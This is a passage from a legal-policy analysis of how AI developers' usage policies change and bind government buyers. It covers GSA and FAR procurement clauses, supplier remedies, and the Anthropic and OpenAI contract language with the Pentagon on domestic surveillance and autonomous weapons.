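OpenAI then explained that some national security work fitted its mission. According to *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, from the news digest Sumability, OpenAI said it made the change to allow discussions about cybersecurity tools that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI removed the phrase "weapons development", which Sumability reports as the end of that ban, but it kept a prohibition on developing or using weapons. Three months later, Klyman still counted OpenAI among the seven developers with such a rule.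 The change mostly affected other military work, such as logistics, translation and planning.

Meta left the ban on military use in Llama's licence unchanged and instead announced an exception. In November 2024 it said it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Its stated reason was that American open models should become the global standard and help the country keep ahead of China. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta did not publish the terms of the exception, and the ban still applied to everyone else.

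In February 2025, Google changed a different kind of document, the AI principles it had published in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The 2018 principles included a promise not to pursue surveillance that violated international norms or weapons, which it described as technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The 2025 version left the promise out. In the accompanying blog post, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, but did not mention that it had removed the promise.

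OpenAI's and Google's reversals differed legally in an important way, although they were politically similar and The Intercept treats them alike. OpenAI's line restricted customers, who had agreed to it in a contract, whereas Google's promise restricted Google itself, and no customer or member of the public had a contract that would let them enforce it. Withdrawing the promise changed what Google was willing to build and sell but left its usage policy for customers unchanged.

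Anthropic gave more notice of its changes. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August, listed the main revisions a month before they took effect. The company narrowed a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign material because users had complained that it blocked ordinary policy research. It also rewrote its rules on law enforcement, which were cluttered with exceptions for back-office tools, and said the new wording did "not change what is allowed or prohibited".

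The next revision, dated 12 November 2026, is harder to describe as a clarification. Earlier wording quoted by Gizmodo prohibited "determinations on criminal justice applications", while the new text also covers suggestions about whom to investigate. The earlier ban on tracking mentioned a person's location, emotional state and communications. The new one adds movements, online activities, biometrics and associations, and explicitly covers the analysis of old data. Anthropic may always have read the shorter wording this broadly, but a police lawyer in 2025 could reasonably have read it more narrowly.

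Another revision affects civilian agencies. In 2025 Anthropic said that its rules for high-risk uses, including human review, applied only when customers showed a model's output to consumers. It was debatable whether a welfare applicant counted as a consumer. The 2026 text resolves this by naming public benefits and immigration decisions. ConductAtlas also notes a new statement that the policy doesn't categorically exclude any industry, although the section on weapons still restricts what defence contractors can do.

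Anthropic can also now act against customers on weaker evidence. In June 2024 it said it might suspend a customer if it learned of a violation. It now needs only to suspect one, although it has added warnings to the list of possible responses.

OpenAI, Meta and Google all moved towards allowing more government work, and each advertised the benefits of the change more prominently than the restriction it was giving up. Anthropic made its public rules stricter while granting the Pentagon wider exceptions. Both patterns are consistent with governments becoming valuable customers. They also made the public text a worse guide to what the largest government customer could do.

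### How a company changes a contract by itself

Normally, one party to a contract can't change it without the other's agreement. Companies therefore include a modification clause, which says they may change the terms later. When they do, they give some kind of notice and treat customers who keep using the service as having accepted the change.

Anthropic uses all of these steps. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) treats access as agreement, its 2024 business terms reserve the right to update the policy, and it now offers to email customers when it changes its terms or usage policy. OpenAI's *Business terms* require customers to follow its policies and to make sure that their own users do.

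A small police department that pays monthly for Claude through the ordinary commercial service might have believed before 12 November 2026 that it was allowed to ask for a list of promising leads. ConductAtlas captured the new policy on 21 October, so the department would have had at least three weeks to notice it. If it simply kept sending prompts, Anthropic could argue that the department had accepted a ban on such requests.

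American courts don't always accept such arguments. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration. The customer paid his bill automatically by credit card and had no reason to visit the site. The appeals court held that he was not bound, because customers have no duty to keep checking whether their contract has changed.

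Even with proper notice, a court may refuse to enforce a new term that is too different from the old ones. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the bank had announced an arbitration clause in leaflets mailed with customers' bills, relying on its right to change the terms of their accounts. A California court refused to enforce the clause. It reasoned that customers who let the bank adjust matters already in the contract, such as fees, had not agreed to let it add an entirely new subject.

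An unlimited right to change the terms can also make some of them unenforceable. In 2009, a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the online terms of Blockbuster, the video rental company, because Blockbuster could change the clause at any time and so was not really bound by it. This gives companies a reason to accept some limits on their power to amend, such as a notice period.

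David Horton's *The Shadow Terms* (2010), which focused on procedural terms such as arbitration clauses, argued that modification clauses weaken the case for trusting markets to keep standard-form contracts fair. That case relies on a minority of customers who read the terms and so protect everyone else. But even these customers have little reason to read a contract before signing if the company can replace it next month. To stay informed, they would have to check every later version indefinitely, which would take far more work than reading the first.

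In *Set in Stone?* (2013), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor compared 264 consumer software licences from 2003 with the versions in use in 2010. About 39 percent of the licences had materially changed at least one of the terms the study tracked. On average the licences became longer and more favourable to the seller.

Most of the licences kept all of the tracked terms for seven years, which is less change than Horton's argument might suggest. AI usage policies have been far less stable. Anthropic made two substantial revisions in about fourteen months, and OpenAI went from a ban on military use to a system of approvals in less than two years. Software licences from the 2000s are probably a poor guide to contracts for a technology whose capabilities change every few months.

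Large customers can negotiate for stable terms, as federal agencies do when they buy through Carahsoft. Federal purchasing rules also restrict material changes to a contract after the government awards it. This fits fairly well with the prediction that companies would keep the right to change terms for small customers but give up much of it to large ones.

These protections, however, apply only to changes that hurt the customer. When OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, armies that wanted the models benefited and other customers were unaffected. The people with most reason to object were those an army might harm or watch, but they had no contract with OpenAI and no right to be notified. A company can therefore remove a restriction that protects outsiders much more easily than it can add one that burdens customers.

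Journalists and archivists can partly make up for a lack of notice by comparing successive versions of a public page, but they can't do this with an exception in a private contract. The Intercept had to sue the Pentagon to obtain about 400 pages on the July 2025 agreements, and officials blacked out many of those pages.

### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic's policy assigns enforcement to its Safeguards Team but doesn't say who may rewrite the policy or approve an exception for a government, beyond referring to "Anthropic's judgment". OpenAI's approval clause is just as vague about whose approval a customer needs.

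In practice, decisions this large go to the chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael of the Pentagon between December 2025 and March 2026, and announced the company's refusal himself. A chief executive normally answers to a board of directors, which could have ordered him to sign or replaced him with someone who would.

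Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profits against a stated public purpose. In its complaint, Anthropic emphasises that Delaware law allows its board to consider safety and ethics. This protects directors who turn down a lucrative contract, but it doesn't oblige them to keep any particular restriction. The law gives directors wide discretion over that balance, so a board could probably also defend supplying the military without conditions if it concluded that doing so served the public.

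Stockholders can sue to enforce this balance, but customers and the public cannot. Listing a company on a stock market can greatly reduce the stake stockholders need to sue. In a private company, those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed one, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, listing cuts the required stake from $2 billion to $2 million. A pension fund that objected to a change in the usage policy could then sue, as could an investor who thought the policy was losing the company too much business. Either would struggle to win if the directors had made an informed decision and had no conflict of interest.

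A stock market listing also gives a company more reason to be honest about its policy. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about things that matter to the share price. If a listed company advertised a ban on mass surveillance while secretly exempting a major customer, investors who lost money when the exemption became public might have a claim.

It is harder to tell whether a stock market listing makes a company more likely to drop its restrictions. Investors may dislike losing a large government customer, and Google and Meta were both listed when they changed position. But OpenAI was unlisted and controlled by a nonprofit board when it deleted its ban, and outside stockholders could not have forced the change at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Employees have sometimes had more influence than investors. Google made its promise in 2018 because its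 staff objected to military work, and it kept that promise for almost seven years.

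## Whose terms prevail when an agency buys, and what remedies remain

The way an agency buys largely determines how much of a company's usage policy stays in a federal contract. Most purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Different parts of the FAR start from different default terms, and some AI agreements fall outside it.

### Six ways to buy a model

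Agencies most often buy AI under Part 12 of the FAR, which covers products a company already sells commercially. Part 12 has long directed agencies to buy software under the licence the public gets, provided the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The company's terms, including its usage policy, are therefore the starting point. Tillipman adds in Washington Technology that a company doesn't have to give the government broader rights than its other customers. An agency can ask for them, but the company has to agree and will often want something in return.

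Many agencies get AI as an add-on to software they already use, for example by switching on Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini. The existing software contract then also governs the AI. To change one rule about AI, an agency would have to renegotiate a contract that also covers its email and word processing, so the seller's terms usually stand.

An agency can also order from a GSA schedule, a catalogue of products whose baseline terms GSA has negotiated with each supplier. The agency inherits those terms and has little authority to change them. If GSA accepted a usage policy, the agency generally has to accept it too. This route is getting cheaper. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that GSA had obtained a 40 percent discount on metered use of Claude for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase.

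Part 15 of the FAR covers negotiated contracts. The agency normally publishes a request for proposals with its own terms attached, so negotiation starts from the government's draft. This process gives an agency the most freedom within the FAR to write its own rules on use, but it is slow and expensive, and agencies tend to avoid it for technology that changes quickly.

Other transaction agreements have no default terms, so nothing fills the gap if the parties leave a term out. Either side can write the first draft. But in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its officials to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, so in practice negotiations now start from the Pentagon's wording.

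Finally, an agency may get a model through an integrator, which involves at least two contracts. The developer's contract with the integrator usually starts from the developer's commercial terms. The agency's contract with the integrator follows whichever of the other routes the agency chose. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the developer may also have a direct agreement with the government that does not govern how soldiers use the model through the integrator's system.

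Companies don't always disclose which route they took. OpenAI called its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying its legal form, so outsiders could not tell what OpenAI could do if the Pentagon broke the terms.

### What GSA removes from a supplier's terms

An agency that buys on a company's terms doesn't have to accept all of them. For contracts that GSA awards outside Part 12, its *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (552.232-78, 2018) automatically changes the supplier's licence, terms of service and similar documents. The clause leaves restrictions on use in the contract, such as a ban on tracking people, but removes most of the ways a supplier would normally enforce them.

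The most important provision is paragraph (a)(4), under which a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows. If it thinks an agency has broken the terms, it must pursue a claim under federal law and keep providing the service in the meantime.

Anthropic's public policy lets the company suspend a customer that it merely suspects of a violation. Anthropic probably could not rely on this term to suspend an agency, even if it argued that the policy is part of the contract. The GSA clause overrides any conflicting supplier term, and paragraph (a)(4) would have almost no effect if a supplier could avoid it with a line in its own form. A company that wants the right to suspend an agency should negotiate it separately.

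Paragraph (a)(3) puts the agreement under federal law. It deletes any term that subjects the government to state or foreign law, sends disputes to a court of the supplier's choosing or changes the deadline for a claim. Paragraph (a)(5) rules out binding arbitration unless agency guidance authorises it. It also allows injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) against the government only where a statute explicitly authorises them. A company that discovers unlawful tracking therefore can't expect a judge to stop it quickly under the contract.

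Under paragraph (a)(2), the agreement binds the agency but not its employees personally, so the company cannot sue the analyst who typed the prompt. Paragraph (a)(9) allows audits if the supplier's terms provide for them, but the supplier must pay for them. The only consequence it mentions is an extra charge, which the agency can dispute before paying. Such an audit suits a company that suspects an agency of installing 500 copies of a program after paying for 300, but it is much less useful to one that wants to know what an agency asked a model to do.

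Under paragraph (a)(6), a supplier may revise its terms after award without the government's agreement only if the revisions are not material. A revision is material if it significantly changes the government's rights or obligations, raises prices, lowers the level of service or limits a right that the government has elsewhere in the contract. Material changes require a bilateral modification, signed by both sides. If the supplier merely posts a new policy online, the government has not consented to any part that conflicts with a material term.

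Under paragraph (a)(12), neither the supplier's agreement nor the schedule price list counts as confidential information, so journalists should find it easier to obtain the usage terms of a GSA purchase than those of the Pentagon's classified agreements.

GSA explained in the Federal Register (2018) that standard commercial terms make sense for private buyers but often conflict with federal law. It expected to review about 600 supplier agreements a year, and estimated that a contracting officer and a lawyer spent a combined 3.6 hours on 15 incompatible terms in each one. GSA presented the clause, which had nothing to do with AI, as a way to save that time and cut costs.

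GSA had also proposed that suppliers provide the full text of all their terms, because a web page can change between a company's offer and the award. Suppliers objected to the burden and GSA dropped the requirement, so an agency can still agree to a usage policy through a link.

For purchases under Part 12, GSA uses a companion clause, *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023), whose paragraph (w) is nearly identical. This clause probably matters more for AI, since companies mostly sell their models as commercial products. Its test for a material change is slightly stricter because it covers any term that changes the government's rights, even if the change isn't significant. If parts of the contract conflict, the clause ranks the description of what the agency is buying first, the limits on supplier terms second, and the supplier's own agreement fourth.

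These clauses are part of GSA's regulation, so they do not automatically apply when the Pentagon or another department awards its own contract. They also do not govern other transaction agreements or the private contract between a developer and an integrator. They protect only federal users, so they do not cover a city police department. GSA replaced its collection of standard clauses on 19 October 2026, and newer contracts may have different wording.

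### GSA's attempt to require any lawful use

Neither clause stops a company from restricting what an agency does with a model. On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, GSA published a draft that would have prevented such restrictions for civilian agencies. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), numbered 552.239-7001, gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

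The draft would have overridden usage policies by treating the new clause as part of the description of what the agency was buying, which comes first in the order of precedence. A published ban on tracking would have stayed in the supplier's documents, but the licence would have prevailed whenever the tracking was legal.

The ban on refusals was harder to apply. If a supplier used a separate classifier to block requests to track people, it would presumably have had to switch the classifier off. But the draft did not require companies to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a model trained to refuse those requests might have gone on refusing. The draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so a company could have regained its restrictions for that order if it asked and the agency agreed.

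Contractors objected strongly. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, recalls calling the draft "governance by sledgehammer" because it went beyond protecting the government's data and tried to control the supplier's product. The draft also created a problem for resellers and integrators, because a firm that builds another company's model into its own product can't grant the government a broader licence than it holds.

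GSA softened its proposed clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revised draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the draft also dropped the ban on refusals. The new version focused on protecting government data, for example by forbidding suppliers to train models on it.

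The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were now worried about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement that models be free of ideological bias.

The clause still outranked commercial terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that this precedence could make a contractor responsible for things only the model's developer controlled. It asked GSA to limit the override to rules about the security and confidentiality of government data.

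GSA announced the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause prevails over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts on 6 November. For now it is a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the normal regulation before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows contracting officers to add such changes to existing contracts, but with "appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier should get something in return.

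*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes since June, but not a return of the "any lawful" licence. If the June licence carried over, a usage policy conflicts with the clause only where the policy forbids something the order covers. An agency that wants to track people could write tracking into its order. If the company accepted the order, the order's description of the work would probably outrank the usage policy's ban on tracking. The company's best protection would therefore be to read the order and refuse it.

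The final clause also widened the government's power to stop using a model. The June draft let an agency suspend use until the supplier fixed a performance problem, but the final version allows suspension "at any time". A supplier under GSA's older clauses has no equivalent power. The supplier must also tell the government within seven days about material changes that weaken a model's guardrails or make its answers less truthful.

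### One ban through four contracts

The analyst from the earlier example wants Claude to trace the phones of several thousand Americans, which her agency considers legal. The contract determines whether Anthropic's published ban on such tracking binds the agency.

If the agency bought Claude directly under Part 12, the policy normally came with the licence. The tracing would then breach the contract, unless the agency had negotiated an exception.

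If the agency ordered through the GSA schedule, Anthropic's terms for Carahsoft also include the usage policy, so the tracing is again a breach unless the order describes that work. But Anthropic can't cut the agency off, because GSA's rules require Anthropic to continue the service while it pursues a claim.

Under an other transaction agreement, whether the analyst may do the tracing depends on what the parties wrote. A negotiated ban on mass surveillance would probably make it a breach, while an "any lawful use" clause on its own would allow it.

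When an agency buys through an integrator, Anthropic's policy may bind the integrator but not the agency. The policy is addressed to everyone who submits prompts, but a company can't bind someone to a contract just by describing them in it. If the integrator didn't pass the ban on to the agency, the agency breaks no promise by tracing people. The integrator may still be in breach of its own contract with Anthropic, for example if it promised to make its customers comply.

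Now suppose all four contracts began in August 2026. The analyst has a different project, in which Claude uses company records and guest lists to work out who associates with whom. The policy at the time did not clearly forbid this, but on 12 November Anthropic added people's associations to the ban.

The GSA order is the easiest case. The new ban changes what the agency may do, so it requires a bilateral modification. The Carahsoft terms also generally keep the old policy in place until the agency buys again, so the analyst can continue working until then.

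The outcome is less certain for the direct purchase. The FAR's standard terms for commercial products require both parties to agree to changes in writing, but the FAR's order of precedence ranks a software licence above that requirement. Anthropic could therefore argue that its right to update the policy, which is part of the licence, prevails. GSA addressed this problem in 2018 by placing its own rule on updates above the supplier's terms. Agencies that buy without GSA's clauses don't have the same protection, although a court might still hesitate to let a supplier take away rights that the government had already paid for.

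Whether the analyst can continue could depend on a few words that nobody noticed during the negotiation. An other transaction agreement might refer to the policy "as of 1 August 2026", which lets her continue, or "as updated from time to time", which probably stops her.

The integrator may be in the worst position. If its contract with Anthropic updates automatically, it must now prevent a use it has promised its government customer. It can ask Anthropic for an exception or ask the agency to give up the project, but it has no right to insist on either. A careful integrator would ensure in advance that neither contract could change without the other.

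### What a company can do about a breach

For contracts under the FAR, a supplier's main remedy is the Contract Disputes Act, a 1978 statute that governs claims between contractors and federal agencies. The supplier first submits a written claim to the agency's contracting officer. For claims above $100,000, the officer must decide within 60 days or say when a decision will come. The supplier can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The losing side can appeal to a federal appeals court.

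Suppose a one-year order starts in October and the agency begins the tracking in November. The company learns of it in February and files a claim in March. The contracting officer rejects the claim in May, and the company appeals in July. The order expires at the end of September, quite possibly before a hearing. By then the agency has had up to eleven months of tracking, and the company has had to provide the service throughout.

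Even a company that wins may receive very little, because contract damages normally compensate the injured party for its own losses. An agency that pays its bills while tracking people illegally harms the people it tracks but costs the supplier almost nothing. The company might claim for damage to its reputation, but courts are reluctant to award money for losses so hard to measure. It could also ask for the fee it would have charged to permit the tracking, but if it would never have sold that permission, the court has no obvious price to use. A large AI company would also normally have to pay its own lawyers, because the main statute that lets contractors recover legal fees from the government excludes big businesses.

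A dispute between the US Navy and Bitmanagement, a German software company, shows how long a remedy can take. The Navy had permission to install the company's 3D graphics program widely if it tracked how many people used the program at once. It put copies on hundreds of thousands of computers without properly tracking their use. Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement in 2016 and asked for nearly $600 million. It lost at trial, won on appeal in 2021, and was awarded $154,400 in 2022, which the appeals court upheld in 2025. An AI company whose complaint is that an agency used its model to watch people would probably find its loss harder to value, because Bitmanagement's product had a market price.

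A court can sometimes decide what a contract means without awarding money. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), a contractor disputed the Army's right to order more work under an option, and the appeals court held that the Court of Federal Claims could rule on the question. An AI company could ask for a ruling on whether a ban on "mass surveillance" covers a certain program. Such a ruling may be the company's most useful legal remedy, because the agency would probably follow it in future. But getting one would take months or years, and the company would first have to know about the program.

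A company that stops work over a usage policy dispute takes a legal risk. The FAR's usual disputes clause requires contractors to keep working during a dispute "arising under" the contract. Procurement lawyers distinguish this from a dispute merely "relating to" the contract, and a claim about a usage policy might be only the second kind. Serious breaches by the government can also excuse a contractor from further performance. But a company that stopped work on either ground and lost would itself be in breach, and the government could end the contract for cause and seek its extra costs.

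The government can ordinarily end a FAR contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong, and pay for the work done so far. A supplier has no such general right, and its safest way out is often to wait for the order to expire. GSA's clauses prohibit automatic renewal, so an order ends on its expiry date unless the government agrees to renew it, and the supplier can decline the next order.

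The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements. Tillipman cites the Pentagon's guide, which lets the parties copy the Act's procedures or create their own. An AI company could in principle negotiate a right to suspend service within 48 hours, inspect records or submit disputes to an expert with a security clearance. It could also end up with only a duty to hold talks. If the agreement provides no remedy, the company may still be able to sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, but it would face much the same problems of delay and small damages.

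Termination is also a limited remedy, because it comes after the tracking has happened and doesn't remove a model from a network the company can't reach. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. A company in that position would be litigating whether the government could commandeer its product, and the original breach might hardly matter.

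An integrator can make enforcement easier in one respect, because it is a private company and the special rules that protect the government don't necessarily apply when a developer sues it. The developer may be able to get an injunction or end the integrator's access under their contract. The agency would then lose the service even though it owed the developer nothing, and it would have its own claim against the integrator. An agency that depends on a model might therefore ask the integrator to secure continued access in advance.

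### Whether AI terms of use are enforceable at all

The discussion so far has assumed that a usage policy is a valid contract term and that the difficulty lies in the remedy. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley question whether such terms are valid. They observed that users regularly violated AI companies' terms, yet no company had sought damages or an injunction, and companies had only suspended some accounts. Henderson and Lemley suspected that companies had not sued because the terms would do badly in court.

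Their argument starts with copyright. An ordinary software licence lets a user copy something when the law would otherwise forbid it. If the user exceeds that permission, the owner can sue for infringement, even if the user never signed a contract. But American copyright law protects works by human authors. A model's weights come from an automated training process, and its answers generally have no human author either. If copyright protects neither, the company has nothing to license, and a person who obtains the weights from someone else may have no obligation to the company.

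The company could still sue its own customer for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley think this claim could run into problems too, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Some courts have used this rule to reject contract claims about copying material from websites. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks would help much. They expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest terms to enforce, and think legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

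The argument is most convincing for models that anyone can download. If one agency downloads a model and passes a copy to another, the second agency may never have accepted the licence. Without copyright, the developer would struggle to enforce a ban on military use against the second agency.

It is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer is selling access to a service, and a customer can promise to use a service in certain ways whether or not copyright protects anything inside it. *ProCD* supports this view, since the telephone listings in that case had no copyright protection, but the court still enforced the licence because a contract binds only those who agree to it. Courts have since disagreed about how far this reasoning goes, but a promise not to track people is quite unlike copyright, which concerns acts such as copying and distributing a work.

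Federal contracts also differ because federal law governs them, whereas the rule that Henderson and Lemley rely on overrides claims under state law. An agency that signed a negotiated ban would therefore have difficulty arguing that copyright law overrode it. Even if a supplier did hold a copyright, it would not help much, because a copyright owner can ordinarily recover only money from the United States, not an injunction.

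The lack of lawsuits is also only weak evidence that the terms are invalid. A company that can quickly close a customer's account has little reason to go through a long lawsuit. This explanation is less convincing when the customer is a federal agency, because GSA's rules take away the company's power to close the account.

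## Contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons

A company can claim a breach only if the contract forbids what the government did. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted to prevent fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic asked for fixed prohibitions, while OpenAI mostly accepted limits incorporated by reference, then added stronger language on surveillance after a public backlash.

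### The two exceptions Anthropic wanted

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he asked for two exceptions to "any lawful use".

One was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A model can combine records that each reveal little into a picture of someone's whole life, and do this for millions of people. Amodei told CBS that analysing such data was legal but "never useful before the era of AI" (quoted in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*).

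The other was fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei described as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but current models were too unreliable to control them. As models improve, this objection should weaken, while his objection to surveillance should get stronger.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon may have refused to rule out uses it said it didn't want because the two sides meant different things by "mass domestic surveillance". OpenAI reported that the Pentagon already considered such surveillance illegal, while Amodei's main example of it was legal.

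The Pentagon offered Anthropic some wording on weapons. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a clause that Emil Michael described, under which the department would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". If the department judged an override inappropriate for some weapon, perhaps because an enemy could hijack it, the clause would require nothing. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the Pentagon's new language had made "virtually no progress" on its two limits.

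### What "all lawful purposes" leaves to the law

OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", but requires each use to fit applicable law, the Pentagon's operational requirements and "well-established" protocols for safety and oversight. The reference to applicable law adds nothing to the word "lawful", and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The protocols might restrict the Pentagon more, but the published text does not identify them. Tillipman concludes in Washington Technology that the excerpt gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit an otherwise lawful use.

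The original surveillance terms name the Fourth Amendment, two statutes and an executive order, so how much they exclude depends on those authorities.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant. Courts traditionally held that it does not protect information people hand over to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for location history, holding that police generally need a warrant to get a week of it from a phone company. The police in that case had forced the company to hand over the records, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for location data it bought.

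The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting "electronic surveillance" inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The statute's definition covers intercepting communications and using devices to gather certain other information, so it probably doesn't include buying a file from a data broker.

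Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, sets general rules for intelligence agencies. They may collect information about US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. These procedures permit the collection of publicly available information, which under the Pentagon's 2016 manual includes information that the public can buy. A president can also amend the order without Congress. The National Security Act of 1947, the other statute in the contract, mostly organises the intelligence agencies and contains little about surveillance.

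None of these authorities clearly stops an intelligence agency from buying Americans' location data and analysing it with a model. Neither does the policy Trump set in June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rules out only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to privacy law.

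### From "unconstrained monitoring" to purchased data

The terms that OpenAI published on 28 February barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Several parts of this wording weaken the restriction. An agency that requires a supervisor to approve each search can argue that its monitoring is not "unconstrained". It can also argue that information on sale to anyone is not "private". The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" is awkward, but seems to mean that monitoring is acceptable if those authorities allow it.

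The surrounding sentences also mostly follow existing rules. Under one, private information must be handled in compliance with Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. Another bars domestic law enforcement except as permitted by laws such as the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 statute that restricts using the military to enforce domestic law.

The 2 March amendment was a considerable improvement. It provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals, and records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, thought the amendment's wording went beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

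However, the ban begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman points out that this could reinforce the ban or make it conditional on existing law. If it is conditional, the Pentagon may still do whatever the law allows, including analysing purchased data. But then the sentence about purchased data would have almost no purpose, and courts usually prefer a reading that gives every term some effect, so OpenAI would have a respectable argument in court that the ban is not conditional. Tillipman still reads the overall structure as leaving interpretation to the Pentagon, which would act on its own reading long before a court could consider OpenAI's.

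The word "intentionally" creates another problem. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign smuggling network, and the answer includes the home addresses of 200 Americans who dealt with it. The agency could call the information about Americans incidental because she was investigating foreigners. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to cover such foreseeable results or sets rules for handling them, and the published text does neither.

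Carson also looked for loopholes by imagining himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. Since the amendment cites FISA, he would argue that "surveillance" has the technical meaning that intelligence agencies give it, which excludes the analysis of purchased data. He would argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" involve following someone over time, so a single search is neither. He would also point to the phrase "the Department understands", which seems weaker than a plain statement of a prohibition.

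Carson's argument about surveillance is not very convincing, because the amendment uses the phrase "domestic surveillance", which is broader than "electronic surveillance", the term FISA defines, and it expressly mentions commercial data. The argument about single searches is harder to answer, because the published passages of the contract don't define "tracking" or "monitoring". Carson said only that the Pentagon might interpret the language this way.

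OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This could exclude many of the people most likely to want to analyse Americans' data. But OpenAI did not publish the wording, and military commands have their own intelligence staff outside those agencies.

### "Independently direct" and Directive 3000.09

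OpenAI's contract provides that its system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons if a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The main Pentagon policy on this is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023 before Trump ordered an update.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

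Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

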